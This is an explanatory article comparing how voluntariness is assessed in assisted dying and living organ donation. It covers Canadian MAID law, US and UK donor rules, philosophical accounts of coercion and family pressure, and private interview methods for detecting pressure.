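# Voluntariness assessments in assisted dying and living organ donation

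## The two practices and the checks they use

In assisted dying, a clinician supplies or administers a drug to end a person's life at that person's request. In living organ donation, a living person gives an organ, or part of one, for transplant into somebody else. Most countries allow living donation, and a smaller but growing number allow assisted dying. In both, a doctor does something that would ordinarily be a serious crime, and the person's agreement is a large part of what makes it legitimate medical care. Someone therefore has to establish beforehand that the person agrees freely. A voluntariness assessment consists of the interviews, signatures, waiting times and second opinions used to do this.

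In assisted dying, either the person takes a drug that a clinician has prescribed (self-administration) or a doctor or nurse gives the drug, usually by injection (clinician administration). The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* calls both medical assistance in dying (MAID). Oregon permits only self-administration, and only for terminally ill patients (Oregon Health Authority, *2025 Oregon Death with Dignity Act Data Summary*). The state's deputy health officer told Irish parliamentarians that the patient must be able to take the medication unaided (Jeanne, 2023, *Opening statement*). Taking the drug unaided is some evidence of a settled wish, but the act may be unsupervised because Oregon law does not require a doctor to be in the room.

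A living donor usually gives one kidney or part of the liver, and the liver grows back to nearly its former size. Most donors give to a relative, partner or friend. Some give to a stranger, and others join an exchange in which two or more donor-recipient pairs swap organs because each donor does not match their intended recipient.

### Why agreement carries so much weight

Neither assisted dying nor living organ donation can be reversed. A doctor who learns in the second week of a drug treatment that the patient never really wanted it can stop the treatment. A surgeon cannot usefully return a donated kidney, and a donor whose liver regrows has still had the operation. Assisted dying has the further problem that the only person who could later complain of pressure is dead.

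Donation also lacks the usual justification for surgery, which is that it harms a sick person's body in order to heal it. The donor is healthy, takes on a surgical risk and a small risk of later illness, and gains no medical benefit. Many donors do benefit in other ways, such as from the survival of a husband or a sister, but only because they care about it. If the wish to donate is somebody else's, the donor gains very little to offset the harm.

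Much depends on consent in Canadian criminal law. Under the Criminal Code, helping a person to die by suicide carries up to 14 years in prison. The same maximum applies to taking part in an organ removal while knowing that the donor did not give informed consent, or while being reckless about whether they did. The MAID provisions create an exemption from the first offence. A Justice Department official said in evidence for the Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying's *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder* (2026) that the Code "simply decriminalizes certain offences if certain rules are followed."

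The exemption for assisting a suicide still applies if the person assisting has a reasonable but mistaken belief about any fact on which it depends. Under that wording, a practitioner would not be committing a crime if the patient's family had skilfully deceived them into believing the request was free. The law therefore requires the assessor to have a reasonable belief, but not certainty, that the request was free.

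### Capacity, information and voluntariness

An assessor must establish capacity, information and voluntariness separately. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision. Information means that the person has actually learned the diagnosis or the surgical risk, the alternatives, and the right to stop. Voluntariness means that the agreement is the person's own and not the product of controlling influence by others. The Code lists them as separate criteria. A person must be capable of making health decisions, must give informed consent after hearing of the means available to relieve suffering, and must have made "a voluntary request" that, in particular, did not result from external pressure.

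An invented case shows how the third can fail alone. A 30-year-old man works in his father's firm, and his sister needs a kidney that he is a match to donate. He can explain the operation, the chance of complications and what dialysis would mean for her if he refused, and nobody has hidden anything from him. But his father has privately told him that he will lose his job and his flat if he says no. This is coercion, the use of a credible threat to make a person worse off, and the man would still pass any test of understanding. Theories of voluntariness disagree about the harder question of how far milder influences count, such as a mother's tears or a sense of duty.

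An assessor also reaches the three findings in different ways. A doctor can test capacity and information by asking the person to explain the decision back, and the answer provides most of the evidence. Pressure mostly happens outside the assessment, at home or on the telephone, and the person under it may have good reason to deny it. So the law supplements the assessor's judgement with other safeguards, including witnesses with nothing to gain, second opinions and chances to withdraw.

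### A request under Canadian law

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer asks her doctor about MAID. The Code protects health professionals who give information about lawful MAID, so the doctor may tell her what the law allows, but counselling a person to die by suicide remains an offence. A doctor or nurse practitioner must then judge whether her natural death is reasonably foreseeable. The Code does not require a specific prognosis in months for this. If her death is reasonably foreseeable, she falls under Track 1, the route Parliament opened in 2016. People whose death is not reasonably foreseeable fall under Track 2, which Parliament added in 2021 after a Quebec court ruling.

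Her written request comes first. She signs and dates it before an independent witness, after a practitioner has told her that she has a grievous and irremediable condition. If she cannot sign, another adult who does not stand to gain from her death may sign in her presence and at her express direction. The witness must be an adult who understands what kind of request it is, and must also sign. The Code excludes anyone who knows or believes that they will benefit from her death, owners and operators of the facility where she lives or receives treatment, and unpaid carers. A paid care worker may be the witness unless they are one of her two assessors. The Code does not exclude relatives as such, and it does not require the witness to ask her about pressure.

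Next, two practitioners examine the request. The one who will provide MAID must judge that the patient meets every criterion, including voluntariness, and the second must confirm this in writing. Under the Government of Canada's test of independence, neither may be the other's mentor or supervisor. Neither may know or believe that they will benefit from the patient's death, apart from ordinary payment for the service. Neither may have any other connection to the colleague or the patient that they know or believe would affect their objectivity. The Code prescribes no method for finding out whether a request is free. It does not mention seeing the patient alone, and leaves such matters to professional standards.

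Track 1 has no minimum waiting time. Immediately before the act, the practitioner must offer the patient a chance to withdraw and must obtain express consent. The only alternative is a written arrangement, made while the patient is still capable, that names a day and gives consent in advance in case the patient loses capacity before then. Words, sounds or gestures of refusal or resistance cancel the advance consent, but involuntary responses to contact do not. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) reports that 785 people died under such an arrangement in 2024, or about one in twenty Track 1 deaths.

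Now give the same woman a progressive neurological illness from which she will not soon die. Under Track 2 she needs everything above, except that the waiver of final consent is closed to her, and several further steps apply:

- If neither practitioner has expertise in her condition, one of them must consult a colleague who does and share the result with the other.
- The provider must ensure that she knows of the means to relieve her suffering, including counselling, disability support and palliative care where appropriate, and has an offer of consultations with the people who provide them.
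- Both practitioners must discuss those means with her and agree with her that she has seriously considered them.
- At least 90 clear days must pass between the start of the first assessment and the act. The first practitioner may shorten this if both assessments are complete and both practitioners believe that she is about to lose capacity.

The 90 days are a minimum. Health Canada found that the median time from request to death for Track 2 in 2024 was 118 days. Assessments ran for more than a year in 38 cases, and practitioners waived the minimum for 50 people.

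The woman can stop the process at any time and in any manner. Either practitioner can also stop it by finding that she fails a criterion, though she may apply again after a refusal. No clinician has to take part, and no court, committee or official has to approve the case before she dies. Of the 22,535 requests that Health Canada counted for 2024, 16,499 ended in MAID, 4,017 in death from another cause, 1,327 in a finding of ineligibility and 692 in withdrawal. Assessors found about 26% of Track 2 requests ineligible, compared with about 3% of Track 1 requests. These findings cover every criterion, so they don't measure how often assessors detected pressure.

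Provinces may set stricter rules than the Code but not looser ones. For example, the Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying noted that Alberta's Bill 18, which received Royal Assent in May 2026 and was then awaiting proclamation, would limit MAID to people likely to die within 12 months.

Federal law may change too. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) describes a government proposal to let people request MAID long before they would receive it, and repeats that the decision must be voluntary and "free from external pressure." The department's *Bill C-41* (2026), the official statement on the bill's constitutional effects, explains that advance requests would be possible only in provinces and territories that have their own legislation for them. The bill would also make permanent the exclusion of people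 whose only condition is a mental illness, which otherwise lapses on 17 March 2027. Members of Parliament voted 225 to 89 in November to send the bill to committee, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). Advance requests are the larger change for assessors, because the person who made the request may no longer be able to confirm it when MAID is provided.

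### A kidney donor in a US transplant programme

Two sets of national rules govern living donation in the United States. One sets the conditions a transplant programme must meet to take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme. The other is Policy 14 of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that sets the rules for transplant hospitals.

Suppose a woman rings a hospital to ask about giving a kidney to her brother. A donor coordinator, often a nurse, takes the call and asks about her health and her reasons for calling. Many programmes ask donors to make this call themselves, which keeps relatives from volunteering them. She can withdraw at this stage by not ringing back.

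If she goes on, the hospital must provide her with an independent living donor advocate, a person or team whose task is to protect her interests. The advocate may not take part in her brother's care or in the decision to give him a transplant. But the hospital that appoints the advocate also performs the transplant. The advocate checks that she has received and understood the information about the evaluation, the surgery, the medical and psychosocial risks and the need for follow-up. The rules do not explicitly give the advocate the power to veto the donation.

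A psychiatrist, psychologist or qualified social worker then carries out a psychosocial evaluation and has to assess whether her decision is free of inducement, coercion and other undue pressure. Inducement matters because paying for an organ is a federal crime. Doctors separately test her kidney function, blood type and general health, and look for infections and cancers that could harm her or her brother.

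Most programmes bring the results to a selection meeting of surgeons, kidney specialists, social workers and the advocate. Any serious medical or psychological finding can end the process there. Under OPTN policy, a high suspicion of coercion or illegal payment rules a donor out. Her brother's doctors can decline to transplant him, but they cannot overrule a refusal by her or the donor team.

Before surgery, the donor signs a statement that she is willing to donate, is free from inducement and coercion, and knows that she may decline at any time. The hospital must also offer her a protected and confidential way to withdraw, so that her family need not learn that she changed her mind. National rules do not set an interval between this consent and the operation, although the tests usually take weeks. She can withdraw until the anaesthetic takes effect.

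In both her case and the Canadian one, the person's refusal ends the process at once, but others must still assess their agreement. In Canada, two practitioners each judge the whole request, whereas the American hospital has one specialist assess whether the donor is under pressure and another defend the donor's interests.

### Legal requirements in seven jurisdictions

Other legal systems put more weight on repeated requests or outside approval. In Oregon, the patient makes two oral requests and one written one. According to FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 127 § 127.850*, a copy of the statute as of March 2026, the prescription must come at least 15 days after the first oral request and 48 hours after the written one. A waiting period does not apply if the attending physician confirms that the patient will probably die before it ends. Nolo's *Oregon's Death With Dignity Law*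 explains that the prescribing doctor must also offer the patient a chance to withdraw, and that the patient must have a psychological examination if either of the two doctors involved thinks the patient's judgement is impaired. The doctor asks the patient to tell the next of kin but cannot insist on it, which is sensible when the next of kin may be pressuring the patient.

The remaining rules come from Victoria's Voluntary Assisted Dying Act 2017, the Dutch euthanasia act of 2002, the UK's human tissue legislation and section 8 of the German Transplantation Act. The Canadian and Oregon entries below follow statute text current to March 2026. The others give long-standing provisions, and anyone applying them should check for later amendments, especially in Victoria and Germany, where legislators were considering reforms to these rules in 2025.

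| Place and practice | Who examines the agreement | Repetition and interval | Body beyond the clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Track 1 | Two independent practitioners; one witness to the request | Written request, then final consent (waiver possible); no minimum interval | No prior approval |
| Canada, Track 2 | The same, with expert consultation if neither knows the condition | Written request, then final consent; 90 clear days from first assessment, with an exception for imminent loss of capacity | No prior approval |
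| Oregon, assisted dying | Attending and consulting physicians; two witnesses | Two oral requests and one written; 15 days and 48 hours, with exceptions near death | No prior approval |
| Victoria, assisted dying | Coordinating and consulting doctors; two witnesses | Three requests; nine days from first to last under the 2017 Act, with an exception near death | Health department permit before; review board afterwards |
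| Netherlands, assisted dying | The doctor who will act, and an independent doctor who sees the patient | No fixed interval | Regional review committee, after the death |
| US, living donation | Psychosocial evaluator and donor advocate | Written consent; no fixed interval | No outside approval of the individual case |
| UK, living donation | Donor's clinician, and an independent assessor who interviews donor and recipient | No fixed interval | Human Tissue Authority must approve before surgery |
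| Germany, living donation | A doctor informs the donor in the presence of a second, uninvolved doctor | No fixed interval | Living donation commission gives an opinion before surgery |

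## Deciding which influences make an agreement involuntary

Outside influences, such as relatives' opinions, doctors' recommendations and a shortage of money, affect every decision to offer a kidney or ask to die. An assessor who insisted on uninfluenced agreement would approve nobody, so she has to decide which influences make an agreement involuntary. Braun, Henking and colleagues (2026), in *Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz*, a German paper on requests for assisted suicide, point out that pressure comes in degrees but the assessor has to answer yes or no, and that ethicists disagree about where to draw the line.

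### Freedom from control

Much later work starts from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which treats an action as voluntary if nobody else controls it. Faden and Beauchamp place influences on a scale from coercion, which always controls the action, to persuasion, which never does. Coercion is a threat of harm so severe that the person cannot resist it, while persuasion leads someone to accept a view because of the reasons given for it. Manipulation, such as slanting information or playing on guilt, falls between them. Whether it controls an action depends on how easily the person can resist it, so the same appeal to guilt may control one sister but not another.

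Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Concept of Voluntary Consent* that an action is voluntary if it is intentional and substantially free from controlling influences. They reject a third condition, authenticity, which *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* would add. Authenticity requires that the choice fit the person's own values. This requirement could count against a man who had never done anything for his brother and now offers him a kidney, even though his values may have changed.

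Nelson and colleagues also say that their theory is not value-laden. In principle, then, an assessor could find that another person controlled a donor without first deciding whether that person had behaved badly.

### The four conditions of Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman

Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, think that the assessor does have to judge behaviour. They wrote about people joining medical studies and took their model from the law of informed consent. An influence makes a decision involuntary only if it meets all four of these conditions:

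- It is external. Fear, confusion or false hope may make a decision incompetent or unwise, but not involuntary. They cite a US Supreme Court ruling that upheld a murder confession by a man who said hallucinated voices had coerced him, because he had no evidence of coercion by the police.
- It is intentional. Another person must be trying to affect the choice.
- It is illegitimate. By generally accepted moral norms, the other person has no right to act in this way.
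- It causes the decision. If the person meant to agree anyway, the pressure may be reprehensible but the agreement stands.

In family cases, whether an influence makes an agreement involuntary depends mostly on whether the influence is legitimate. On this model, a wife may tell her husband that she will leave unless he joins a study that treats his drinking, because spouses are free to end a marriage. His doctor may not threaten to stop treating him unless he joins, because the doctor owes him loyalty. If the husband joined because of his wife's threat, his decision would count as voluntary even if he found her threat much harder to resist than the doctor's.

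That looks odd if voluntariness is about the state of the husband's will. But a test based only on how hard an influence is to resist also has odd results. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (Kiener, 2021) compares two ways of getting someone to sell a sofa. A person struggling with a mortgage would find an offer of a million pounds nearly irresistible, yet the sale is valid. Some people might find a threat of a beating easier to resist, but a sale made because of the threat is not valid. Kiener argues that validity depends on whether the influence takes away a fair opportunity to decide freely.

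Examples from research should be applied to donation with care. Appelbaum and colleagues describe a man whose family told him he could no longer live at home unless he joined a study offering free treatment for his addiction. The researchers let him enrol. His relatives were pushing him towards something meant to help him. If a family set the same condition to get a kidney for his brother, they would be asking him to accept surgery for someone else's benefit, and it is much harder to say that they have the right to do that.

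### Telling threats from offers

Most theories of coercion rely on a distinction between threats and offers. Roughly, a threat makes the person worse off if they refuse, while refusing an offer leaves them where they were. Whether someone is worse off depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes a statistical baseline, what would normally happen, from a moral one, what ought to happen. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer on the statistical baseline, because the slave would normally be beaten tomorrow, but a threat on the moral baseline, because he should never be beaten.

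Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the best-known defence of the moral baseline. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that the right baseline depends on what is at issue.

The man whose father will dismiss and evict him unless he gives his sister a kidney would normally keep his job and flat, so on the statistical baseline this is plainly a threat. On the moral baseline, the father could reply that he owes his adult son neither and is only withdrawing a favour. This reply is weak, because a father may be free to stop housing his son and still have no right to make the tenancy conditional on a kidney. The statistical baseline is safer for a voluntariness assessment, since the assessor can find out what the son had reason to expect more easily than what his father owed him.

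Offers usually leave an agreement voluntary, because they add an option. Appelbaum and colleagues make an exception for an offer large enough to make someone ignore or undervalue the risks, but acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large that is. They interviewed an unemployed man in a study of treatment for opiate abuse who called the $500 payment his most important reason for joining. He also wanted help with his addiction, and valued the free treatment and the clinic's reputation. Because his motives were mixed, it is hard to say whether the money induced him unduly. Research ethicists often call excessive inducement "undue influence", but here the term means the exploitation of trust, dependence or authority. In US organ donation, the assessor does not need to decide whether a payment is excessive, because paying for an organ is illegal whatever its effect on the donor.

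### Influences on a request for assisted suicide

Braun and colleagues apply these ideas to assisted suicide, using a model of the pressures that psychiatric patients experience. They name four forms of influence between people (threats, offers, interpersonal influence and persuasion) and add structural conditions. Their examples are hypothetical, because hardly anyone has studied pressure in assisted suicide directly. An assessor can use the typology to remember what to look for, but not to estimate how often she will find it.

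The clearest threat comes from care staff who say they will stop looking after a patient unless she chooses assisted suicide. A niece's remark, during a conversation about assisted suicide, that she can no longer pay for her aunt's care is harder to classify. By the moral baseline, this is probably not a threat, since the aunt may have no right to the money. Braun and colleagues accept this but still think the remark could strongly affect the aunt's decision.

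One concern is that a patient may hear a doctor's mention of assisted dying as a recommendation, or as a sign that no treatment is left. Victoria's 2017 law therefore barred clinicians from raising the subject first, whereas Canadian professional guidance describes a duty to raise it with patients who might qualify. Critics in Canada have objected to cases in which people heard about assisted dying while applying for help such as a wheelchair ramp. *Choosing how to decide*, a paper on end-of-life decisions, accepts that recommending for or against assisted dying can be undue influence if the patient has not agreed to receive a recommendation.

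Interpersonal influence means telling someone that their choice will have an emotional consequence. A son might tell his mother that he will be angry, disappointed or unable to cope if she goes on living and he has to watch her suffer. Persuasion means giving reasons, for instance that her death would save the family money or that many people in her position choose it. Faden and Beauchamp would say that persuasion never controls a person's decision. Their disagreement with Braun and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Braun and colleagues count one-sided accounts and arguments that only seem rational as persuasion, while Faden and Beauchamp would call them manipulation.

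Researchers disagree about whether an influence must be intentional to make a choice involuntary. Braun and colleagues hold that relatives and clinicians can pressure someone without meaning to, and that it matters whether the person feels pressured. Appelbaum and colleagues hold that a constraint someone merely perceives may not make the choice legally involuntary, but is still an ethical problem because the person is deciding on a mistaken belief. On either view, an assessor can respond to perceived pressure. For example, if a patient wrongly thinks that her doctor will be annoyed by a refusal, the doctor can tell her that she is mistaken.

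### Family duty

A mother who is a match for her sick daughter may say that she has no choice but to donate. Robert Crouch and Carl Elliott, in *Moral Agency and the Family* (1999), warn against taking this as evidence that she is unfree. They argue that her commitment to her child is part of who she is, and that it is a mistake to picture a free person as someone without ties, whose love and obligations press on her from outside. Requiring donors to be free of family obligation would rule out the people with the best reasons to give.

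Donors' accounts mostly support this. *Ethical Issues in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (Martinelli, Lumer and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 20 people who had given a kidney to a parent, child or sibling and later developed kidney failure themselves. They had more reason than most donors to resent the decision, but they denied having felt pressure and described their obligations as a matter of love and their own will. They may, however, remember less pressure than they felt at the time. The review also reports that some donors called their decision free but hinted at unease over how fast it had gone.

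Abdeldayem, Kashkoush and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Donor Motivations in Living Donor Liver Transplantation*, interviewed 193 liver donors in Egypt. Almost all knew what their families expected, even when nobody had said it clearly. Seven said that refusing could damage their self-image and leave them feeling guilty, and four who were donating to a sibling said they were willing to do so to avoid stress within the family. Every donor described the relationship with the recipient as very close and very good. Such complete agreement is a reason to treat these answers with caution, particularly because the institute's own staff were screening the donors for surgery.

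Crouch and Elliott's argument fits the mother better than it fits those four siblings, because she is acting on a duty she accepts. A brother who donates to keep the peace may accept no such duty and only fear what his relatives will do if he refuses. Both might say "I have to", but an assessor can tell them apart by asking what each expects to happen after a refusal. The mother will probably talk about her daughter's health, and the brother about the rest of the family.

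Families may also expect more of some members than of others. Among the Egyptian donors, 11 wives donated to their husbands but no husbands donated to their wives, and there were 21 mothers and 8 fathers. But sons outnumbered daughters by 43 to 19, and nearly two-thirds of all the donors were male. These figures do not show that women were under more pressure overall, and medical suitability may explain part of the pattern. Still, they give assessors good reason to ask how a particular relative came to be the donor.

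### Feeling like a burden

People who ask for assisted dying often say that they do not want to be a burden. Since 2019, official annual reports from Canada and Oregon have recorded this concern for roughly a third to three-fifths of those who died, depending on place and year. Clinicians supply the information and can list several concerns for one patient. The figures therefore show how common the concern is, but not whether it led patients to choose assisted dying or whether anyone encouraged it.

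The same words can describe different situations. One man has always hated depending on people and does not want his daughter to give up her job. Another has a daughter who tells him every week what his care is costing her. A third wrongly believes that his daughter resents him. Under Appelbaum and colleagues' conditions, only the second man's request may be involuntary, and only if his daughter means to push him towards death. The third man needs to talk with his daughter before anyone acts on his request.

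If a mother's love for her family is part of her moral agency when she gives a kidney, it is hard to dismiss a dying father's wish to spare his children. But while the mother thinks her daughter's health is worth an operation, the father may have come to believe that his own life is not worth the burden it places on others. He may have learned this from the way they treat him. An assessor should not refuse his request merely because he is thinking of his family, but she has good reason to ask how he came to that belief.

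### Whether the option itself creates pressure

David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die* (1992), argues that an option can harm people even if they choose sensibly. For example, someone who hasn't been invited to dinner is absent by default, but once invited, he can stay away only by declining, and his host may expect a reason. Similarly, a right to assisted death makes staying alive a choice, and the relatives who look after a dependent patient may want to know why he makes it. If he can't satisfy them, his life may become so uncomfortable that death is the better option, even though he would have been better off without the choice.

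Velleman does not need to claim that this man's request is involuntary, because the man may be reasoning well about a situation that the law has made worse for him. An interview cannot solve that problem, so Velleman objects to the legal right itself.

Patients on dialysis or a ventilator already have to choose whether to go on living, because they may refuse treatment, and few people would take that right away to spare them from having to justify staying alive. This comparison answers only part of the argument, because assisted dying extends the choice to many more people. Defenders of legalisation can also argue that prohibition harms patients who want to die and cannot get help. A rule that only the patient may raise the subject would stop others from suggesting assisted dying, but everyone would still know that the option exists.

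Braun and colleagues note that in several countries most requests for assisted dying have come from educated and fairly well-off people. This is evidence against the fear that the option puts pressure mainly on the poor. It is weaker evidence against Velleman's argument, since rich people can also feel that they must justify their existence to their children.

### Poverty and missing care

In recent years journalists have reported on disabled or chronically ill Canadians who requested MAID mainly because of poverty, bad housing or the prospect of homelessness. Some of them received it. Appelbaum and colleagues' model would normally treat these requests as voluntary, since nobody arranged the hardship to obtain them. They argue that if poverty made consent involuntary, no poor person could validly consent to join a study.

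Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, explains that the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti counts a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, by some objective standard such as well-being. This would cover someone who asks to die because she cannot get a place to live. The usual objection is that a patient who will die within a day without emergency surgery has no acceptable alternative, yet her consent is obviously valid. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* uses this case as a decisive counter-example. Olsaretti has some room to reply, since the patient may be choosing the operation for the good it will do her rather than because she has no acceptable alternative.

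*Assisted dying, disability and voluntariness under social injustice* (Braun, 2026) avoids the surgery objection by returning to coercion. Braun argues that a proposal can be coercive if it comes from an agent who is subjecting the recipient to continuing injustice, as in the case of the slave owner. She treats the state as such an agent when it unjustly fails to give disabled people adequate support, and argues that also making assisted dying available can create coercive pressure to choose death. Unlike a surgeon, who did not cause the patient's illness, the state is responsible for the missing support. Braun concludes that requests driven by suffering from injustice that the state could remedy are not voluntary enough for a decision that demands a high standard of autonomy.

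Kayla Wiebe and Amy Mullin take the other side in *Choosing death in unjust conditions* (2023). They understand autonomy as governing oneself in pursuit of the goals and commitments one cares about, and they deny that injustice necessarily takes it away. A person can have fewer options than she is entitled to, and little hope of more, and still judge her situation accurately. They also argue, on grounds of harm reduction, that refusing a request for assisted death leaves the person in the same conditions, still without the housing or care she needs, and denies her the one form of relief she asked for.

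Braun's argument depends on treating the state as a single agent that makes a proposal. A critic can object that a legislature makes no proposal to anyone by permitting MAID, and that the office that refused the home care does not want anyone to die. The slave owner, in contrast, uses the beatings to get what he wants. Wiebe and Mullin's harm reduction argument supports granting a request that has already been made, but if such requests are routinely granted, a government may feel less need to fix the housing. Braun is more convincing about what the state owes, while Wiebe and Mullin are more convincing about how refusal affects the person making the request. Neither argument solves the assessor's problem, because the law requires the request to be voluntary, so she cannot grant one she judges involuntary just because refusal would be cruel.

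### Two accounts applied to four cases

The table shows how two of the accounts apply to four invented cases. For Nelson and colleagues, whether a constraining situation undermines voluntariness depends on the circumstances and the person's psychological capacities.

| Case | Appelbaum and colleagues: external, intentional, illegitimate and causal | Nelson and colleagues: substantial freedom from controlling influences |
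|---|---|---|
| A mother gives her daughter a kidney. Nobody asked her to, but she says that she has no choice. | Voluntary. The sense of duty is her own. | Voluntary. Nobody controls her. |
| A wife says that she will leave unless her husband gives their son part of his liver. He agrees for that reason. | Unclear. She may end the marriage, but perhaps not on these terms. | Involuntary if the threat controlled him, whatever her rights. |
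| A disabled woman asks for MAID after two years without home care. Nobody suggested it. | Voluntary. Nobody intended to influence her choice. | Possibly involuntary, depending on her circumstances and how far she can withstand them. |
| A son threatens to stop visiting unless his father asks for assisted dying. The father had already decided to ask. | Voluntary. The threat did not cause the decision. | Voluntary, if the threat had no effect on him. |

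The verdicts on the husband and the disabled woman can depend on which account is used. The accounts disagree about whether the wife's rights matter in the husband's case and, in the disabled woman's case, about whether a situation can control someone without anybody intending it. The father's case is easy in theory, but an assessor who hears about the son's threat will seldom have proof of what the father had decided before it.

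### When the law names only "external pressure"

Canada's Criminal Code requires a voluntary request that, in particular, did not result from external pressure. On a plain reading, this wording covers two of Appelbaum and colleagues' conditions, that the influence is external and that it causes the request. It does not require that anyone intended the pressure or lacked the right to apply it. German law is closer to the full model. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires a decision free from improper influence or pressure. Braun and colleagues trace this wording to an earlier ruling on treatment, in which the court gave the example of holding out the prospect of disadvantages to a patient who refuses.

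A Canadian assessor should therefore not dismiss pressure because a relative meant well. If the aunt asks for MAID after her niece's remark about money, the assessor has to find out whether the request results from that remark. Braun and colleagues advise looking for ways to relieve such pressure. If somebody finds another source of funding, the aunt's answer afterwards will be better evidence than a guess about what she would have wanted. The phrase "in particular" also implies that a request can be involuntary without external pressure. For example, a father whose daughter lies to him about his care options is not deciding freely, even though she has not pressured him.

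This wording leaves open whether poverty counts as external pressure. *Assisted death in eating disorders* (Roff and Cook-Cottone, 2024) reports that many countries exclude requests made under pressure from others, and that "others" can include society in general. Taken literally, this could cover both missing home care and what Velleman describes, and no interview could rule out such pressure. Two careful assessors might agree on every fact about the disabled woman in the table and still reach opposite findings. Each should record what support is missing, whether she says the lack of it decided the matter, and what anyone has done to obtain it. The consultations that Track 2 requires may not produce that support.

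The assessor also has to decide how to handle doubt, which can be enough to stop an assisted death or a donation even when it would not invalidate consent to a drug trial. Appelbaum and colleagues say that the law presumes a research participant's consent to be voluntary, and that only clear proof of all four conditions should overturn the presumption. That rule does not apply to MAID, where the provider must find, rather than presume, that the request is voluntary, or to US donation, where a high suspicion of coercion is enough for a refusal.

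## Interviewing the person alone and screening for family pressure

Assessors find family pressure mainly by talking to the person in private. Canada's Criminal Code does not specify how practitioners should hold this conversation, but the British rules for living donors are detailed. Before a living donor's operation in the UK, an independent assessor must interview the donor and the recipient and report to the national regulator, which decides whether the transplant may go ahead. The assessor does not need a medical qualification, does not read the donor's medical notes, and must have no connection with the clinical team or with either patient.

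Most of the steps below come from the Human Tissue Authority's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015), updated in April 2024. Its web page for professionals, *Living organ donation assessments*, shows a further update on 5 October 2026, so assessors should check the current text. The same steps suit assisted dying with some changes, mainly because there is no recipient to interview.

### The interview in order

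The assessor first asks relatives to leave. The donor must have some time alone with her, and others may attend the rest of the interview only for a specific need. If she does this with everybody, she can present it as routine, and nobody has to ask for privacy in front of the person they are afraid of. On a video call, the recipient must not stay on the line, even with the camera and microphone off, and the assessor can ask the donor to show her the room. Colleran and Doherty (2023) point out in *Examining assisted suicide and euthanasia through the lens of healthcare quality* that Canadian practitioners may also assess requests for medical assistance in dying (MAID) remotely. The same precaution makes sense there, although a camera cannot show whether someone is waiting outside the door.

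Any interpreter must be a professional with no tie to the donor, the recipient or the clinical team. Relatives may never interpret, and hospital staff may do so only if interpreting is their job. The assessor explains the interpreter's role beforehand and records their name and organisation. If nobody suitable is available locally, the assessor can use a telephone service. Martinelli and colleagues caution that clinicians cannot fully verify what even an independent interpreter conveys. An assessor who is fluent in the donor's language may avoid this problem by working without an interpreter.

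She then asks how the idea first came up. A donor can simply say no to "Is anyone putting pressure on you?" but has to describe events to answer "How did you find out that your sister needed a kidney, and what happened next?", which gives her details to follow up. In assisted dying, she needs to know whether the patient, a relative or a clinician first mentioned it.

This question is worth putting to both donor and recipient. De Groot, Schipper and colleagues (2012), in *Decision making around living and deceased donor kidney transplantation*, held group discussions with Dutch donors and recipients. Thirteen of the 15 people who had received a living donor's kidney described a spontaneous offer, but only 9 of the 20 donors did. The donors and recipients were not matched pairs, and some donors may not have mentioned that their offer was spontaneous. Still, recipients may remember an offer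 as freer than it felt to the donor.

The assessor next asks what would happen at home if the person refused. The British guidance does not prescribe this question, but it helps distinguish duty from fear. The man whose father will fire and evict him unless he gives his sister a kidney can easily deny being under pressure. It is harder for him to hide the threat if the assessor asks him to imagine telling his family tonight that he has changed his mind. He may manage it, but he has to invent a calm evening and say who would be there and what his father would do. The assessor can ask a patient who has requested assisted dying the same question about deciding to live another six months.

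The assessor also asks who the person depends on for money, housing and care. The answers show who could apply pressure, though dependence does not prove that anyone has. *‘Too difficult’ or just too dangerous?* (Donaldson, Neal and Jones, 2025) describes an Oregon man who moved into a woman's house and made her trustee of his finances shortly before his assisted death. She then sold his house. Prosecutors charged her with criminally mistreating him, and the matter came to light only through a fraud investigation. According to Donaldson and colleagues, nobody investigated whether she had influenced his decision to die. Questions about where he lived and who managed his money would have given an assessor a reason to look further.

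Financial reward may also influence a donor's decision. The Human Tissue Authority gives the example of a recipient who pays for a family holiday after the transplant and takes the donor along. The holiday may be unrelated to the decision to donate, or it may be the only reason for it, so the assessor asks both people what the arrangement means to them.

UK regulations require a separate interview with the recipient. The assessor asks whether the recipient has pressured the donor or knows of anyone who has. In Scotland, the Human Tissue Authority also requires the assessor to ask whether anyone has pressured the recipient to accept the organ. In assisted dying, an assessor would normally need the patient's permission to speak to relatives, and should not tell them what the patient has said.

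UK policy then adds a joint interview, except when the donor is giving to a stranger through the national scheme. The assessor watches how the donor and recipient interact and asks again about pressure and reward. Seeing who answers the questions, and whether the donor looks at the recipient before speaking, is more useful than hearing the donor repeat a denial, which adds little to what she said in private.

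Finally, the assessor compares the accounts with each other and the documents. Siblings bring birth certificates, and couples or friends may bring photographs from across the relationship. If the accounts conflict, she asks about the differences directly but tactfully and records the answers. A conflict may be innocent, because people misremember who said what at a family dinner. Accounts that match word for word may have been rehearsed.

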